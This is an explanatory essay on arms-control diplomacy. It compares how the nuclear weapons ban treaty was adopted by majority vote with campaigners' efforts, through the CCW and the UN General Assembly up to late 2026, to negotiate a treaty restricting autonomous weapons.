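# The nuclear ban treaty as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons

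## What is the nuclear ban treaty, and how was it made without the nuclear powers?

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or nuclear ban treaty, outlaws nuclear weapons for the states that join it. In July 2017, 122 states adopted it at the United Nations, although no nuclear-armed state took part. Campaigners want governments to make a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, by majority vote and outside the forum where military powers can block it. As with the TPNW, the aim would be to make the weapons seem illegitimate even among states that refuse to join.

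An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli-made Harpy is an early example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The drone circles until its sensor picks up a radar signal of the right kind, then dives onto the transmitter and explodes. A person decides to launch it, but nobody picks the radar or confirms the attack. According to *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, the main worries about such weapons are that machines lack the judgement and compassion on which the laws of war rely, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when an attack goes wrong.

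States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. The CCW's members decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so a single state can block a proposal. In December 2021 most members wanted to begin work on binding rules. A minority that included Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed this, and the meeting settled for a mandate to "consider proposals". The following March, Russia refused to adopt the experts' agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva. Human Rights Watch reports that the group spent two of its five days on procedure and the other three in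 informal talks.

### From the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a mandate

The nuclear ban also began after talks stalled in an existing forum. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, bars every other member from having nuclear weapons, and commits all members to pursue disarmament in good faith. Its members hold a review conference about every five years and try to agree a final document by consensus. Many non-nuclear states came to see the bargain as one-sided because the promised disarmament talks had not happened and the nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals.

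At the 2010 review conference these states began to argue less about the balance between arsenals and more about what a detonation would do to people. This approach, called humanitarian disarmament, regulates weapons mainly because of the harm they do to people. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014, where victims and technical experts described the effects of nuclear use and testing. The last conference, in Vienna, led to the Humanitarian Pledge, which called on NPT members to renew their commitment to a binding agreement and to work with international organisations and civil society towards prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, 127 states support the pledge.

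The next NPT review conference, in 2015, failed to agree on a final declaration. The pledge's supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. There, 138 states voted to set up an open-ended working group, a body that any member state may join, to develop legal measures for a world without nuclear weapons. The group met in Geneva during 2016 and recommended negotiating a treaty.

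Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa sponsored a resolution to act on that advice, as the Associated Press (2016) reported. It went first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, in which every member state has a seat. On 27 October 2016 the committee approved it by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Sends 22 Texts to General Assembly*. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises voted against and the fifth, China, abstained, as Kazinform's *UN votes for nuclear weapons ban negotiations launch* noted. A committee vote is only a recommendation. The decision itself came on 23 December, at an evening session where sixteen fewer states voted: 113 in favour, 35 against and 13 abstaining, in the tally of the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes Main Part of Seventy-first Session*.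 (Human Rights Watch's history gives 123 as the Assembly's figure, but that was the committee's.)

The opponents had explained their objections in October. Robert Wood, for the United States, saw no "legal gap" to fill. He argued that the obstacles to disarmament were technical problems and the security situation, and that a ban would address neither. France's delegate feared damage to the NPT and objected that the resolution broke with decision-making by consensus. Russia's delegate raised the objection most relevant to any attempt to repeat the method. He said that an effort to ban nuclear weapons might carry some weight if all the nuclear-weapon states were willing to take part, but that they were not willing and would not be.

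Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic give the humanitarian argument much of the credit for this result. In their account, the success of the cluster munitions treaty encouraged non-nuclear states to frame nuclear weapons in the same humanitarian terms, which led to the three conferences. But both organisations advocate this method, and the votes that October afternoon suggest it played a smaller role. The United Nations recorded 143 states supporting a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons, 135 supporting one based on the Humanitarian Pledge, and 123 supporting negotiations on a ban. Opposition rose from 16 to 33 to 38 across the three resolutions. At least twenty states therefore accepted the humanitarian premise but did not vote for the treaty talks.

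A large majority against nuclear weapons was not new either. On the same day, 128 states voted to repeat an old request that the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus, negotiate a convention against using nuclear weapons. Earlier requests had produced no such convention. In its resolution on the ban, the Assembly noted that two decades of multilateral nuclear disarmament talks at the UN had yielded no concrete outcome. The humanitarian conferences seem to have given an existing majority a shared argument and a group of governments ready to lead. Frustration with the consensus forums gave that majority a reason to stop waiting for the nuclear powers.

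### The negotiations and the vote of 7 July 2017

The UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2017) called a conference in New York to negotiate a binding prohibition of nuclear weapons, encouraged every member state to take part, and invited international organisations and civil society to contribute. The Assembly's rules of procedure would apply unless the conference agreed otherwise. *States discuss rules for nuclear ban negotiations* (Pytlak and Acheson, 2017) reported that over 100 states met on 16 February to discuss the rules.

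In the first session, from 27 to 31 March, delegations from 132 states heard experts and set out their positions. The second, from 15 June to 7 July, produced the text. About four weeks of negotiation is very little for a disarmament treaty. Human Rights Watch attributes the speed mainly to the absence of the nuclear-armed states, which had declined to come. The states that did come largely agreed on the treaty's purpose and scope. An Austrian ambassador closely involved in the talks also named the "high unity of purpose among the negotiating States" as a key reason.

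On the last morning, the conference's president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, asked whether there was consensus on the treaty. Those present responded with a standing ovation, according to the International Peace Bureau's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty adopted*. The Netherlands, a NATO member, then asked for a vote. In that vote, 122 states voted in favour, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained.

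The conference's rules required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. Abstentions do not count under the Assembly's rules, so the treaty needed 82 of the 123 votes cast for or against. It would still have passed if forty supporters had voted against it. Under the consensus rule, the Dutch objection alone would have blocked it. Singapore's abstention would not have, because an abstention does not count as an objection.

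Under the voting rule, the treaty would probably have passed even if all its opponents had taken part. If the 38 states that voted no in the First Committee had all come to New York and joined the Dutch in voting against, 122 votes would still have been about three quarters of the total. Those states could, however, have slowed the drafting, proposed exceptions and won over some of the treaty's supporters. A consensus rule would also have changed the drafting, because every government would have known that the final text had to satisfy the least willing among them. A ban as complete as this one would be very unlikely to have survived until the last morning.

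Zatat and Lederer (2017) reported in *More than 120 nations adopt treaty to ban nuclear weapons* that all the nuclear-armed states had boycotted the meeting. Sanders-Zakre (2017) wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* that these states and their treaty allies dismissed the agreement as irrelevant and possibly dangerous.

### What the treaty requires, and who has joined

Article 1 forbids a party, under any circumstances, to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, to transfer or receive them, or to use or threaten to use them. A party also may not let another state station nuclear weapons on its territory, or assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. These last two clauses matter especially to countries that rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*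 (2026) reprints the text, which permits no reservations, so a government cannot exempt itself from any clause when it joins.

The drafters also provided two ways for nuclear-armed states to join. A state may dismantle its weapons first, then join and submit to verification. Or it may join while still armed, in which case it must take its weapons off operational status at once, submit within 60 days a plan for destroying them, and finish by a deadline that the parties set. A state that hosts another state's weapons must have them removed promptly. The treaty leaves the parties to designate a body to verify the dismantling.

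Members that have never had the weapons have other duties. They must keep up their safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, or conclude one if they have none. They must help people under their jurisdiction who were harmed by nuclear use or testing, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Parties that are able to must contribute aid. A party may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice, and if it is fighting a war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

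The treaty needed fifty ratifications to enter into force. Honduras supplied the fiftieth on 24 October 2020, and the treaty took effect 90 days later, on 22 January 2021. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that it now has 75 parties and that another 26 states have signed without ratifying. Together these make up just over half of the world's 197 states, as counted in the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Some states that voted for the text have not ratified it. Even Brazil, one of the six sponsors of the 2016 resolution, had not done so by March 2026.

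None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor lists another 33 "umbrella" states, whose security policy depends on an ally's nuclear weapons, and 29 of them are in Europe. Only five European states are parties: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Malta and San Marino. The treaty binds only its parties, and whether it has any effect on other states is a separate question from how its supporters got it adopted.

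The treaty's first Review Conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. In the declaration, they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every state outside the treaty to join, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Japan declined to attend, even as an observer. Consensus is easier in the ban treaty because its main opponents are not members, whereas the NPT's members, which include nuclear powers, had failed in May to agree on a final document for the third time running.

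### The independent route: landmines and cluster munitions

Two earlier weapons bans came about without a General Assembly mandate. In the mid-1990s a CCW review conference tightened the rules on landmines but stopped well short of a ban. In October 1996, 75 states that favoured a ban met in Ottawa, where Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by challenging them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Governments worked on the text at meetings in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, adopted the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997, and returned to Ottawa to sign it at the end of the year.

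Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Israel had used them heavily in Lebanon in 2006, yet states at the CCW's review conference that year did not agree to negotiate on them. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own talks. Forty-six states endorsed the goal in Oslo in February 2007, and 107 adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The rules of both conferences allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but neither had to use it.

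An independent process needs a government willing to convene it and find the money. Norway, for instance, paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend. A General Assembly process needs a majority in the Assembly, but it has the UN's staff, premises and standing.

The two routes also differ in who may negotiate. To take full part in the Oslo talks of 1997, a state had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a ban by the end of the year; otherwise it could only observe. The Dublin conference had a similar condition. The Oslo condition did not keep out every doubter. The United States came seeking a geographic exception and looser definitions, and campaigners helped to defeat both. A conference that the General Assembly convenes is open to all UN members, whatever they think of its purpose. The nuclear-armed states could have proposed amendments and voted in 2017, and the participants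 were like-minded only because those states chose to stay away.

Campaigners and the Red Cross had more access to the independent talks on landmines and cluster munitions than to the UN talks on the nuclear ban. At the cluster munition talks, non-governmental groups had nearly the same standing as states, but could not formally propose treaty language or adopt the final text. A US negotiator complained that the landmine talks, with campaigners sitting at the table, had been "a free for all". At the UN in 2017, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross spoke in the open plenary sessions, but had to leave when delegates negotiated the final wording in private.

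## Could a treaty on autonomous weapons be made the same way?

The idea that a ban could work without the countries that own the weapons is older than the TPNW. *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013), by the British non-profit Article 36, argued that such a treaty was achievable because the nuclear-armed states could not block it. Article 36 argued that the treaty would still put pressure on those states by making the weapons politically harder to keep, giving investors a reason to leave the companies that make them, and preventing allies that joined from letting nuclear weapons pass through their ports. It did not expect the nuclear-armed states to change their policies at once, but it cited research on the landmine ban as evidence that a strict treaty can create widely respected norms even when many states do not join.

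After the vote of July 2017, the disarmament group Mines Action Canada drew six lessons from the nuclear ban for the campaign against autonomous weapons:

- Banning a weapon is easier before anyone has used it. Almost 72 years passed between Hiroshima and the TPNW.
- Talking about human harm, law and morality gives a stake to states that have no say in debates about military balance.
- Governments that talk about state security are no more rational than their critics, since both start from values.
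- A treaty that mainly sets a norm can still matter. Mines Action Canada took the hostile reactions of the United States, Britain and France as a sign that they expected it to.
- Governments should listen to scientists, thousands of whom had already called for a ban on autonomous weapons.
- The great powers should not decide whose security counts, so the talks should be "open to all states and blockable by none".

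What happened in New York supports the last of these well. It gives less support to the advice about acting early, because a ban that came seven decades late shows the disadvantage of waiting but not that an early ban is feasible. That advice is also out of date. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine.

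### Four features of a successful process

In 2022, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic compared the nuclear ban with the landmine and cluster munition treaties and attributed all three successes to the same causes. They found that in each case the participants shared a purpose from the start, could decide by vote, worked to a deadline and included a wide range of states, experts and campaigners. The possibility of a vote mattered even when nobody called one, because each delegation knew that the others could go ahead without its agreement. Deadlines kept each process to between seven and fifteen months.

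A common purpose is the hardest of these features to copy in the General Assembly, because the Assembly cannot limit participation to states that support a treaty. The nuclear powers stayed away in 2017, but states that are developing autonomous weapons might attend. They would be more likely to do so if the treaty would regulate many of these weapons instead of banning them all, since they would then have details worth bargaining over.

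Some governments feared that a treaty made outside the UN would lack authority. Human Rights Watch and the clinic replied that the UN secretary-general is the depositary of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and that states had joined them in large numbers. In late 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties, compared with 126 for the CCW. The cluster munition treaty is weaker evidence, because it had 110 parties, fewer than the CCW and about as many as a typical CCW protocol.

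Other governments wanted the military powers to take part in the negotiations. The two organisations answered that any state could join an alternative process, and that more than half of the countries with cluster munition stockpiles had taken part in the Oslo talks. They saw the nuclear powers' absence from the TPNW talks as an advantage because it removed opposition to an ambitious text. A government that wants the rules to bind the main users of autonomous weapons will find the cluster munition example more reassuring than the TPNW.

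On security, they pointed out that supporters of a treaty already worry about arms races and about irresponsible states or armed groups getting the weapons. A treaty could also cover development and production, whereas the laws of war concentrate on use. This is a fair answer to the charge that humanitarian talks ignore security, but it does less to reassure a government that fears its rivals will keep the weapons it gives up.

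### Which forum, and which precedent?

Campaigners have changed their minds about where to negotiate a treaty more than about the goal. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (December 2021) already named an independent process and the General Assembly as alternatives to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (June 2022) set out the same two routes. The coalition cited the landmine and cluster munition treaties as examples of the first, and the TPNW and the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, as examples of the second.

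That summer the CCW's experts again failed to agree on anything of substance. Article 36's *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) argued that each failure made it harder to defend the CCW as the only "appropriate forum". It singled out Norway, the Netherlands and Germany for defending the CCW in this way. Norway's position was surprising, since it had gone outside the same forum in 2006 to start the cluster munition talks. Four years after the paper, no government had yet opened treaty negotiations elsewhere.

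In May 2025 Elizabeth Minor, then an adviser at Article 36, ruled out the CCW in *Code and Conflict*, arguing that Russia, the United States and others would keep blocking a mandate there and that talks would need either a General Assembly vote or a government willing to convene them. By August 2026 Minor was head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, and the coalition was asking for negotiations in the CCW after all. A review conference was approaching and the experts had a draft text, so the coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called the exact forum "less important than starting the process itself". After the conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere".

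Few of these groups rely on the nuclear ban alone. Mines Action Canada comes closest. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots cite the nuclear ban alongside older treaties, and campaigners quoted by UNA-UK, the British association that supports the United Nations, mentioned only landmines and cluster munitions. The choice of precedent matters because the treaties support different claims. The nuclear ban shows that a General Assembly majority can produce a treaty over the objections of the most powerful states. Campaigners have to cite the cluster munitions treaty to argue that countries which make and use a weapon will help write the rules.

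### Two prohibitions and a set of rules

Campaigners want to copy the TPNW's procedure much more than its content. Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, over a complete ban like the TPNW's.

Campaigners want to prohibit systems that people cannot meaningfully control, for instance because users cannot understand how they work or limit where and for how long they operate. They also want to prohibit systems that target people. Minor notes that the ICRC has said it is "difficult to envisage" combat in which using such weapons would not seriously risk breaking the laws of war. Campaigners also object on principle to a machine sorting people as data and killing those who match a profile.

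All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, but states would have to keep them under meaningful human control. Campaigners use this term for the degree of human understanding and control they want the law to require in an attack. Users would need to know what the system will treat as a target and what could make it go wrong. They would also have to limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, so that they could judge beforehand whether it would be lawful. The Harpy, which finds and attacks radars, could probably stay in service if its operators kept to such limits.

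In the draft rules that the CCW's experts were discussing in March 2025, Minor found broad agreement on how people should control these weapons. The experts had spent much less time on weapons that target people, and in August 2026 Stop Killer Robots complained that states had still not addressed them. Governments have therefore done the least work on the part of the proposal that most resembles the nuclear ban.

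### What earlier campaigns had

Research on weapons bans tends to look at how campaigners describe a problem, whom they win over and where they seek agreement. In these respects the campaign against autonomous weapons has much in common with those against landmines and blinding lasers. It has a worldwide coalition, the backing of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, and plenty of expert advice for diplomats. It has had difficulty with how to describe the weapon and where to seek agreement.

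Landmines were easy to recognise, and so was the damage they did. Aid workers and surgeons collected figures from field hospitals, and photographs of people who had lost limbs made the figures hard to ignore. Blinding lasers had injured few people, because states banned them in 1995, before armies had widely adopted them, but people could easily imagine going blind. The ICRC spent years explaining the injuries to governments at expert meetings, and the United States moved from opposing a ban to supporting one. The ban also covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep the lasers they use to measure distances or guide bombs.

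When campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013, they had no comparable group of victims. Autonomous weapons also have no typical appearance and cause no characteristic wound, since a missile inflicts the same injury whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. The name "killer robots" attracted attention, but it also helped opponents dismiss the problem as science fiction. The nuclear campaign did not have this difficulty because survivors of the bombings and tests could describe what had happened to them.

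Mines Action Canada replies that waiting for victims would repeat the mistake made with nuclear weapons. The ethical objection does not depend on a casualty count either. Some arms-control scholars have advised campaigners to rely more on the ethical objection, because the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers may weaken as the technology improves. The proposed ban on systems that target people follows the same reasoning, since better sensors would not make such systems acceptable.

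There is also now some evidence of victims. Stop Killer Robots cites reports that link military AI to civilian harm in Gaza and Iran. However, the Israeli systems that Minor describes in Gaza drew up lists of targets for people to approve, so they were not autonomous weapons in the strict sense. She argues that when people approve targets at great speed, the result can be much the same as using an autonomous weapon.

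Limited support among states is also less of a weakness than it was in 2020, when only about 30 states supported a ban and scholars judged the issue unready to leave the CCW. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty, though many of them want regulation rather than a general ban.

### One drone, two settings

The most fundamental difference from the nuclear ban is that autonomy is a function, not a type of weapon. Engineers can add it to a drone, a gun or a missile, and operators can turn it on for one part of a mission and off for another. Minor mentions the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone among models whose makers advertised autonomous features. Public information in 2025 suggested that people still chose the targets.

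Suppose a drone has two settings. In the first, its software marks what looks like a tank on the operator's screen, and the drone attacks only if the operator confirms. In the second, the operator draws a box on a map, and the drone attacks any tank it finds there without further confirmation. The same aircraft is therefore an autonomous weapon system only in the second setting, whereas a nuclear warhead is a nuclear weapon whatever its settings.

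A treaty modelled closely on the TPNW would need a rule that covers this drone. If it banned any weapon capable of autonomous attack, it would outlaw the drone even for governments that always use the first setting, and many of them would refuse to join. If it banned only the second setting, governments could lawfully build and stockpile the drone even though an operator could turn on the forbidden function from a menu. Some scholars therefore think a ban on autonomous weapons as a category cannot work, and would prefer a general legal duty to keep weapons under human control.

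The two-tier approach comes close to that advice. It would let the operator use the second setting against tanks if the box was small enough, the flight short enough and the software predictable enough for a person to judge the attack in advance. If someone loaded a new target profile (the set of sensor readings that the system treats as a match) so that the drone searched for people, using the drone in that setting would be illegal. The model treaty described in Stop Killer Robots' *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* covers weapons that apply force after matching sensor data to such a profile, whatever the weapons look like.

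Governments still disagree about the wording. The CCW text that Minor discusses described systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Delegates argued over the "and/or", and over whether to cover only "lethal" systems, which would narrow the rules. Minor argues that states can settle a legal definition only by negotiating one. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), made a similar point when it called the draft a good basis for negotiations and "not an end in itself". This is reasonable for questions of wording, but the argument over "lethal" is also about how many weapons the treaty should restrict, and a majority vote would settle that only for the states that join.

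Governments also worry that a weapons treaty would hold back ordinary technology, because the drone's camera, processor and image-recognition software have close civilian equivalents. Campaigners answer that their rules would apply only to weapons. Italy, among others, supported the two-tier approach in 2022 partly because it would keep human control without hindering technical progress. The nuclear ban also had to separate military from peaceful uses, but nuclear inspectors have a scarce material to track.

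### Checking software

Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure, seal and check for losses. Autonomy doesn't depend on any material that inspectors could track in this way. If a drone can attack with or without a person confirming the target, an inspector who opened it would find the same motors, camera and processor whichever setting its owner intended to use. Even if a government handed over the code, it could install another version the next day. After a strike, the wreckage might not show whether anyone had confirmed the target. Records kept by the drone or its control station might, but the government that carried out the attack would hold them.

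Campaigners propose lighter checks. Stop Killer Robots suggested in 2022 that parties should report on their systems and that a treaty would strengthen national weapons reviews, in which governments check whether a new weapon is lawful. The landmine and cluster munition treaties also require regular reports to the UN secretary-general, but landmines leave behind victims and fragments that outsiders can find and identify. Minor argues that clear rules would give other governments and the public a standard for judging what armies do, including those of states that never join.

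How much verification matters depends on the treaty's purpose. A treaty meant to stigmatise attacks on people by machines can work with imperfect information, much as the TPNW took effect before its parties had chosen a body to verify disarmament. But if the aim is to persuade rivals to give up a useful weapon together, each will want proof that the others have done so, and governments' own reports will not provide it.

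### Using the CCW's own rules

The CCW's existing protocols are a better guide than the TPNW to what a treaty on autonomous weapons might contain. They ban blinding lasers outright but only restrict some other weapons, such as mines, and the two-tier approach would do both in a single treaty. The laser protocol is also a better precedent for acting early. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026) called for negotiations on a new protocol at that November's review conference.

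The obstacle is the consensus rule, which is a custom of the CCW that the convention does not strictly require. Some scholars had therefore suggested challenging the custom before leaving the CCW. Stop Killer Robots found a way to do so in Article 8 of the convention. Any member can send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN secretary-general, who asks the other members for their views. If a majority agrees, which now means at least 65 states, a negotiating conference follows, and states outside the CCW can also attend.

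By August 2026, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, just enough to pass that threshold. It is far from certain that all of them would use it, because supporting a text is easier than overriding Russia and the United States. Minor found governments such as France, Germany, Britain and Japan cautious about any discussion outside the expert group. Stop Killer Robots did not say how the conference would adopt its protocol. The ban on blinding lasers passed by consensus after the United States changed its position. If an Article 8 conference followed the same custom, Russia could still block the treaty at the end, even though it could no longer stop the negotiations from starting.

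## How far have states moved towards it at the United Nations?

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and more than 150 states have supported the resolution each time. Only 123 supported the committee's 2016 resolution for talks on a nuclear ban. But that resolution led directly to treaty negotiations, whereas the first three on autonomous weapons produced a report, a two-day meeting and a request that the CCW finish its own work. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to spend two more years on a text that may not be binding.

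### A report, a meeting and a request

Austria put forward the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, with more than forty co-sponsors. The sponsors asked the UN secretary-general to collect the views of governments, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry in a report, and the Assembly to put the subject on its agenda for the following year. The First Committee approved the resolution on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2023). Israel and Iran abstained. In the full Assembly that December, 152 states voted in favour (Podar, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, 2024). Stop Killer Robots regretted that the sponsors had not asked for negotiations.

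In 2024 Austria and its partners asked for a meeting in New York. Some supporters had hoped for a more formal step towards a treaty, but a fairly small group of states, many of them with known military ambitions for autonomous weapons, fought to keep the subject in the CCW. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2024) says their pressure limited the meeting to two days, and suggests they feared Assembly talks might lead to results they could not veto. The sponsors also accepted wording that required the meeting to support the CCW experts' mandate. The First Committee approved the weakened text by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024).

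The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. According to Podar, the five extra votes in favour came from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

Officials from 96 countries, about half of the UN's membership, attended the meeting on 12 and 13 May 2025, together with UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaigners. At least two dozen of those countries do not belong to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). Many Caribbean and Pacific governments want rules on autonomous weapons but are outside the CCW or have no diplomats in Geneva, so the New York meeting was a rare chance for them to speak. Delegates could also raise issues that the CCW's experts mostly leave aside. Algeria, for instance, argued that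 these weapons threaten the right to life because they remove human judgement from decisions to kill.

Delegates could not negotiate a text or decide anything, because the Assembly had asked them only to discuss the secretary-general's report and improve their understanding of the issues. The 2016 working group on nuclear weapons had more power, because it could make recommendations.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" but did not provide for another meeting. The Assembly noted the secretary-general's calls for a binding two-tier treaty without endorsing them. It asked the CCW's members to finish their experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations", which left the next step to the forum where Russia and the United States could block it.

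The First Committee approved the resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The roll call in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) shows that Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, while Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Neither Israel nor the United States had voted against the 2024 resolution, so opposition had grown even though the sponsors were now asking for less.

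In October 2026 the First Committee approved a fourth resolution, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities are a poor guide to how many states would vote to open negotiations. Supporting a report or a request to the CCW commits a government to very little, and support can fall quickly when a resolution demands more. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly demanded that people keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Only 118 states voted in favour, with 9 against and 44 abstaining. Britain and France joined Russia and the United States in voting against. Nuclear command is a more sensitive subject, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how many governments will abstain once a text concerns a major power's policy.

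### The experts' text

In Geneva, the CCW's experts had been working since 2023 under a mandate to draft the elements of an instrument by consensus. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The experts' Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from session to session, keeping the wording that seemed to have broad support.

In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that this text was good enough to negotiate on. The number rose to 46 by the end of the year. Another 26 countries took the same position in March 2026, some of them through a joint statement by the CCW's African members, and four more did so at the experts' last session, which began on 31 August. Of these 76 countries, 70 belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. These counts come from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring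 team of Stop Killer Robots.

The experts adopted their final report on 5 September. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions. The experts removed references to ethics and to the weapons' design and development. They also limited the text to the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts had referred to international law as a whole, including human rights.

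References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. Operators need predictability to judge an attack beforehand, and traceability would help investigators find out afterwards why a weapon attacked what it did. A later treaty could restore these references, but its supporters would have to argue for them again.

The 76 countries had expressed support for earlier drafts between May 2025 and the opening of the final session. Some had never said they wanted the result to be legally binding. Human Rights Watch still considered the final text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and hoped the CCW's Review Conference in November would open them.

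### Six days in November

Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States wanted five more years of talks on optional guidelines. It had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

Russia objected on the first morning, 16 November, to the agenda and to the European Union's right to speak. Because the CCW works by consensus, the conference could not formally begin. Delegates talked informally all week to get around the Russian veto, while observers, including the EU, had to stay outside. Interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the conference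 ended without formally adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. He added that many delegations now see the EU as disruptive and hypocritical, because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine and says much less about Gaza.

According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had opposed binding rules, as Russia had. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol; the term "instrument" would leave the document's legal force open.

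The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November. By that evening, negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). They announced an agreement at 4.30 the next morning. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

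The CCW's members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under the laws of war. Government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. According to Rauf, Russia had the words "prohibitions and restrictions" removed, and the members chose "elaborate" over "negotiate". The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the outcome as two years to suggest rules that could be binding or optional.

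This mandate goes slightly further than the one from 2023, because the experts are now to produce an instrument and not just draft elements of one. A government that wants a treaty can argue that this amounts to negotiating one, and a government that wants voluntary guidelines can argue that guidelines would satisfy the mandate equally well. Either can block the outcome the other wants. The General Assembly's mandate for the nuclear ban left much less room for this disagreement because it specified a legally binding prohibition.

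### Would the votes be there?

The Assembly could adopt the same kind of mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Under the UN Charter, it decides important questions by two-thirds of the votes cast and other questions by a simple majority. Supporters would be wise to plan for two-thirds, which would require at least two votes in favour for every vote against, since abstentions do not count.

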